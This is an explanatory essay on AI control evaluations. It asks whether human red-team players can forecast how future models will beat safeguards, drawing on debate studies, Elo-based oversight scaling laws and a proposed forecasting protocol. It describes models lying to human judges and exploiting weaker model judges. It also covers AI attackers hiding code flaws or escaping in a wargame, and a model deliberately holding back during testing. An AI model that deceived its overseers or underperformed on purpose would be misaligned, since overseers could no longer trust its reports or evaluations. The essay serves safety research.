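A single test with human players can't show how a safeguard will do against next year's model, because a projection needs a trend. People and several generations of AI would have to play the same role against the same defence, with the same scoring. If the task, the defence or the scoring changes between tests, nobody can tell how much of the difference in results comes from the players.

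Control evaluations are unlikely to produce such a series, because companies repair a safeguard when it fails. The closest thing is research in which a judge who can't read a text takes advice from an expert who has read it but may be lying. The expert stands in for the misaligned AI and the judge for the safeguard.

### People as the experts, then models

Michael and colleagues used people as the experts in 2023 because they wanted the strongest players available, and models were still poor at arguing. The questions were about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Experts could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine, and in the human debates judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Judges were right after 84% of debates with human experts and 78% with GPT-4 as the experts. After consultations with a single adviser, they were right 74%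 of the time when the adviser was human and 80% when it was GPT-4.

GPT-4 looked safer than a person as a single adviser mainly because it was bad at lying. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were right less often when GPT-4 was honest (74%) than when it was lying (87%), perhaps because its clumsy lies were easy to spot, while honest advice never fully removed the judge's doubts.

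Michael and colleagues took this as evidence that as future models become more skilled, debates should become more accurate and single advisers more misleading. The judges' mistakes supported this prediction. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that a better debater would make less often. In 52% of the consultations that judges got wrong, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a better liar would make that harder. But the trend had only two data points, GPT-4 and people, and the gaps between them could have been due to chance. The researchers also added the single adviser and the AI players only in the last few months of the experiment.

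A year later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested the same idea on a range of models. It kept the hidden stories and verified quotations, but all the experts were models, and people served only as judges. The researchers made 20 debaters of varying skill from four models, for example by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. When a model judged, its verdicts were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive single advisers. Human judges facing one of the strongest versions were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% with a single adviser, compared with 60% with no help. They were less accurate after debates between weaker models.

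Both parts of the 2023 forecast therefore held up, at least for this task. The same kinds of mistake also recurred. Judges failed to extract the key evidence in 74% of the mistaken consultations, and the honest debater chose poor quotations in 67% of the mistaken debates. The accuracy figures are harder to compare across the two experiments because Khan and colleagues selected their 21 judges from a group of 30, fixed the number of rounds and used different questions. Any of these changes could explain a rise from 84% to 88%.

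### What newer models did

No later study seems to have compared people and newer models as experts on a hidden text. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) kept the hidden text but used models as both debaters and judge. Other researchers kept the human judges and changed the task.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of people and a model in the same role. Quiz takers answered ten questions while chatting with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner argued for the wrong answer on a random half of the questions. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer the partner had argued for.

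People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. An honest human partner raised this to 78.0% and an honest Claude to 82.4%, while a dishonest human lowered it to 62.4% and a dishonest Claude to 55.1%. Averaged across honest and dishonest partners, accuracy was 70.2% with a human and 68.8% with Claude. Advice from a partner who was dishonest half the time therefore didn't improve accuracy, and the 1.4-point gap between the human and Claude, the more persuasive adviser, could be chance.

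The human players of 2023 were a better guide to how well later models would lie than GPT-4 was. Claude got quiz takers to choose the wrong answer in 46% of its attempts, while the paid human partners succeeded in 35% of theirs. The tasks differ too much to compare these rates with the earlier 40% for people and 13% for GPT-4, but this time the model did better than the people. A developer who projected only from GPT-4's clumsy lies would have expected single advisers to remain fairly harmless.

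Claude's lead also depended on how long the quiz had run. It began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question, mostly because people became harder to deceive. Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline in a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, which was significantly better than people only at deception. They compared it with the earlier group of human partners rather than recruiting new ones. A projection from a single conversation could overstate what a model would achieve over many.

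Results with human players could also understate what a stronger system could do, because a model can earn trust before it lies. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had participants discuss five questions with the same adviser. In one experiment, the fifth was a question the participant had confidently answered correctly, and a model argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had seen the correct answers to the first four questions, 67% gave up their own answer if the model had been right all four times, compared with 21% if it had been wrong all four times. When participants never saw the correct answers, the model's record made no significant difference. In another experiment, participants went along with a model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time, and a good record helped the model more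 than it helped the person. Giving a human stand-in more conversations might therefore not be enough to match what a model could do with the same number.

The newest evidence on debate with human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, and there was no hidden text. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that human judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, reaching 70.1% after debates.

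| Experts | Task | Human judges' accuracy, single adviser | Human judges' accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | Questions on a hidden story | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | The same | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Hidden stories, with other questions and judges | 78% | 88% |
| People (Liu and colleagues) | Quiz | 70% | Not tested |
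| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Liu and colleagues) | The same | 69% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | Science and technology, about half the judges misinformed | 49% | 58% |

The studies in the table differ in more than the strength of the model, so they don't show that human judgement steadily collapsed as models improved. Carro and colleagues deliberately included many judges who started with a false belief, and their judges had no verified quotations. Only the experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues had people and a model do the same task.

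The human results correctly predicted that better liars would make single advisers less useful, and that debate would help human judges more than a single adviser would. Nobody could have used them to predict the percentages. They were also a poor guide to results with models as judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's, from 85.3% to 79.0%.

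*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One debater proposed an answer, and a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

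The 2023 experiment could hardly have revealed this condition, because its experts always knew more than its judges, who hadn't read the story, and software did much of the checking by verifying quotations. Even if people are excellent stand-ins, a projection from their results can fail because the test held constant something that later turned out to matter.

Researchers also keep changing the defence. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a new way of settling disagreements between two advisers beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Results with the new method can't simply be added to a series of results that began with debate.

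### Putting people and AI on one scale

Chess organisers compare players who have never met by giving each an Elo rating, which they estimate from wins and losses against other opponents. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did the same for games between an AI that tries to defeat oversight and one that guards against it. Each model received one rating as an attacker and another as a guard. If the attacker's rating is A and the defence's is D, then

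P(attacker wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and every 400 points multiplies the attacker's odds by ten.

If a human team defeats a safeguard 20% of the time, its odds are 1 to 4, which puts it 400 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 241 Elo points below the defence. An AI rated 300 points above the team would be 59 points above the defence and would win about 58% of the time.

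Even if the 300 points are exactly right, the team's own win rate needs to be measured precisely. If the 20% came from two wins in ten independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's chance of winning would run from about 13% to 88%. With 20 wins in 100, it would run from 45% to 70%.

Somebody also has to justify the 300 points. Engels and colleagues started from a general measure of ability, the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that skill at a particular game is flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, and flattens again once there is nothing left to gain. The projection depends heavily on the slope of that line. For an AI 300 points above the team in general ability, it would look like this:

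| Attack points gained per point of general ability | AI's projected chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 89% |

The slope differed a lot between the four games Engels and colleagues studied. More capable models were better attackers in Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden traitor, and in a game about hiding flaws in computer code. They were hardly any better at misleading a judge in debates or at escaping in a simulated wargame. A developer therefore can't use the slope from one safeguard to project results for another.

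All the players in those games were models. A human red team has no Chatbot Arena rating, so its results can't help to estimate the slope. That estimate requires results from several generations of AI attacking the same safeguard. Human players can show how much better than current models a player can do, as the human liars of 2023 did.

### Where ratings break down

A team that never wins has no rating, because the formula would place it infinitely far below the defence. An evaluator can still project an upper bound on a stronger AI's chance of winning. Sixty straight failures put the team's own upper bound at about 4.9%, which rises to about 22% for an AI 300 points stronger. The AI's real chance could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

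A win rate also combines two skills, making attacks work and keeping them unnoticed. Suppose the human team wins 20% of the time because 40% of its attacks work and half of those go unnoticed. An AI whose attacks always work but are no harder to notice would win 50% of the time, so it could not reach the projected 58% without better concealment. Something similar happened in the code game, where more capable models wrote working flaws more often, but the guard noticed working flaws about as often as before.

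Ratings may not carry over to a different judge either. Khan and colleagues had human judges assess two of their weaker debaters, which models had rated 139 points apart. By the formula, the higher-rated one should win 69% of debates between them. But the two had very similar results with human judges, and Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. Even with the same judges, a rating applies only under the conditions of the test. In the persuasion experiments, for example, the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when it had to write at human length and speed.

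The most serious problem is that a stronger system might use a kind of attack nobody has tried. A rating is based on how often a player won with the methods it used, and the formula is built on the assumption that a better player will win somewhat more often. If an AI finds a method that the defence can't counter, its chance of winning could jump from 20% to nearly 100%, and nobody could predict this from the earlier scores.

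If success rates barely rise with attackers' capability, that does not show that a defence will hold against stronger systems. In the wargame, more capable attackers hardly won more often, and Engels and colleagues suggest this may be because all the models used similar strategies. The result could mean that the defence holds up against more capable attackers, or that none of them found a new strategy. Training can produce new strategies. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training models to debate improved their mathematics, but the models also learned to exploit the weaker model that judged them.

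### A forecast that could fail

To find out whether projection works, researchers need to forecast the next model's result and then check the forecast. Elasky and colleagues propose a rule that is ready for such a test. It predicts whether debate will help based on two things measured in advance: whether the critic is better than the judge, and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. They found the rule from the same five pairings it explains, so they rightly treat it as a hypothesis. A fair test would apply it to new pairings before anyone has seen the results.

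The developer would first freeze a copy of the safeguard so that nobody repairs it during the experiment. A human team and at least three generations of models would then attack it with the same access, time and number of attempts. The people scoring the attacks shouldn't know who made them. If the safeguard includes human reviewers, each player needs new reviewers from the same pool, because reviewers remember earlier attacks. Khan and colleagues avoided a similar problem by never giving a judge two questions about the same story. The developer also has to keep the old models running. OpenAI has deprecated GPT-4.5, which Jones and colleagues used in their first experiment, so that model would be hard to include in a later comparison.

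Suppose the three models win 5%, 9% and 15% of the time, and the human team wins 40%. On the Elo scale, the models gain about 105 points per generation. If that continues, the next model should win about 25% of the time. One group of forecasters would see only the AI results, and another would also see the human results. Both would record their predictions before the new model plays.

A test of the new model needs enough attempts to distinguish its win rate from the last model's 15% and the human team's 40%. If the model wins 25 of 100 independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 35%, which excludes both figures. If it wins 5 of 20, the interval runs from about 9% to 49% and excludes neither.

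One accurate forecast could be luck, so the developer would have to repeat the test with other safeguards and later models. If forecasters who see the human results do no better than those who don't, the results add nothing to the projection, although human players may still find faults. The forecasters should also list the kinds of attack that players have used and estimate the chance that the new model will succeed with one that isn't on the list. If their forecasts are accurate except when a new kind of attack appears, ratings are useful only while attackers keep to familiar methods. If the model holds back, an accurate forecast would look too high, so the test should include a planted fault to check for this.

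Researchers could start with something harmless and cheap, such as the quiz that Liu and colleagues used, which already has results for people and two models. They could add newer models one at a time, with a new human group in case quiz takers have become more or less trusting of AI. Lying to a stranger about a quiz question is much easier to study than an attack on a company's safeguards. If forecasts fail even on the quiz, developers would have little reason to trust them for a real safeguard.
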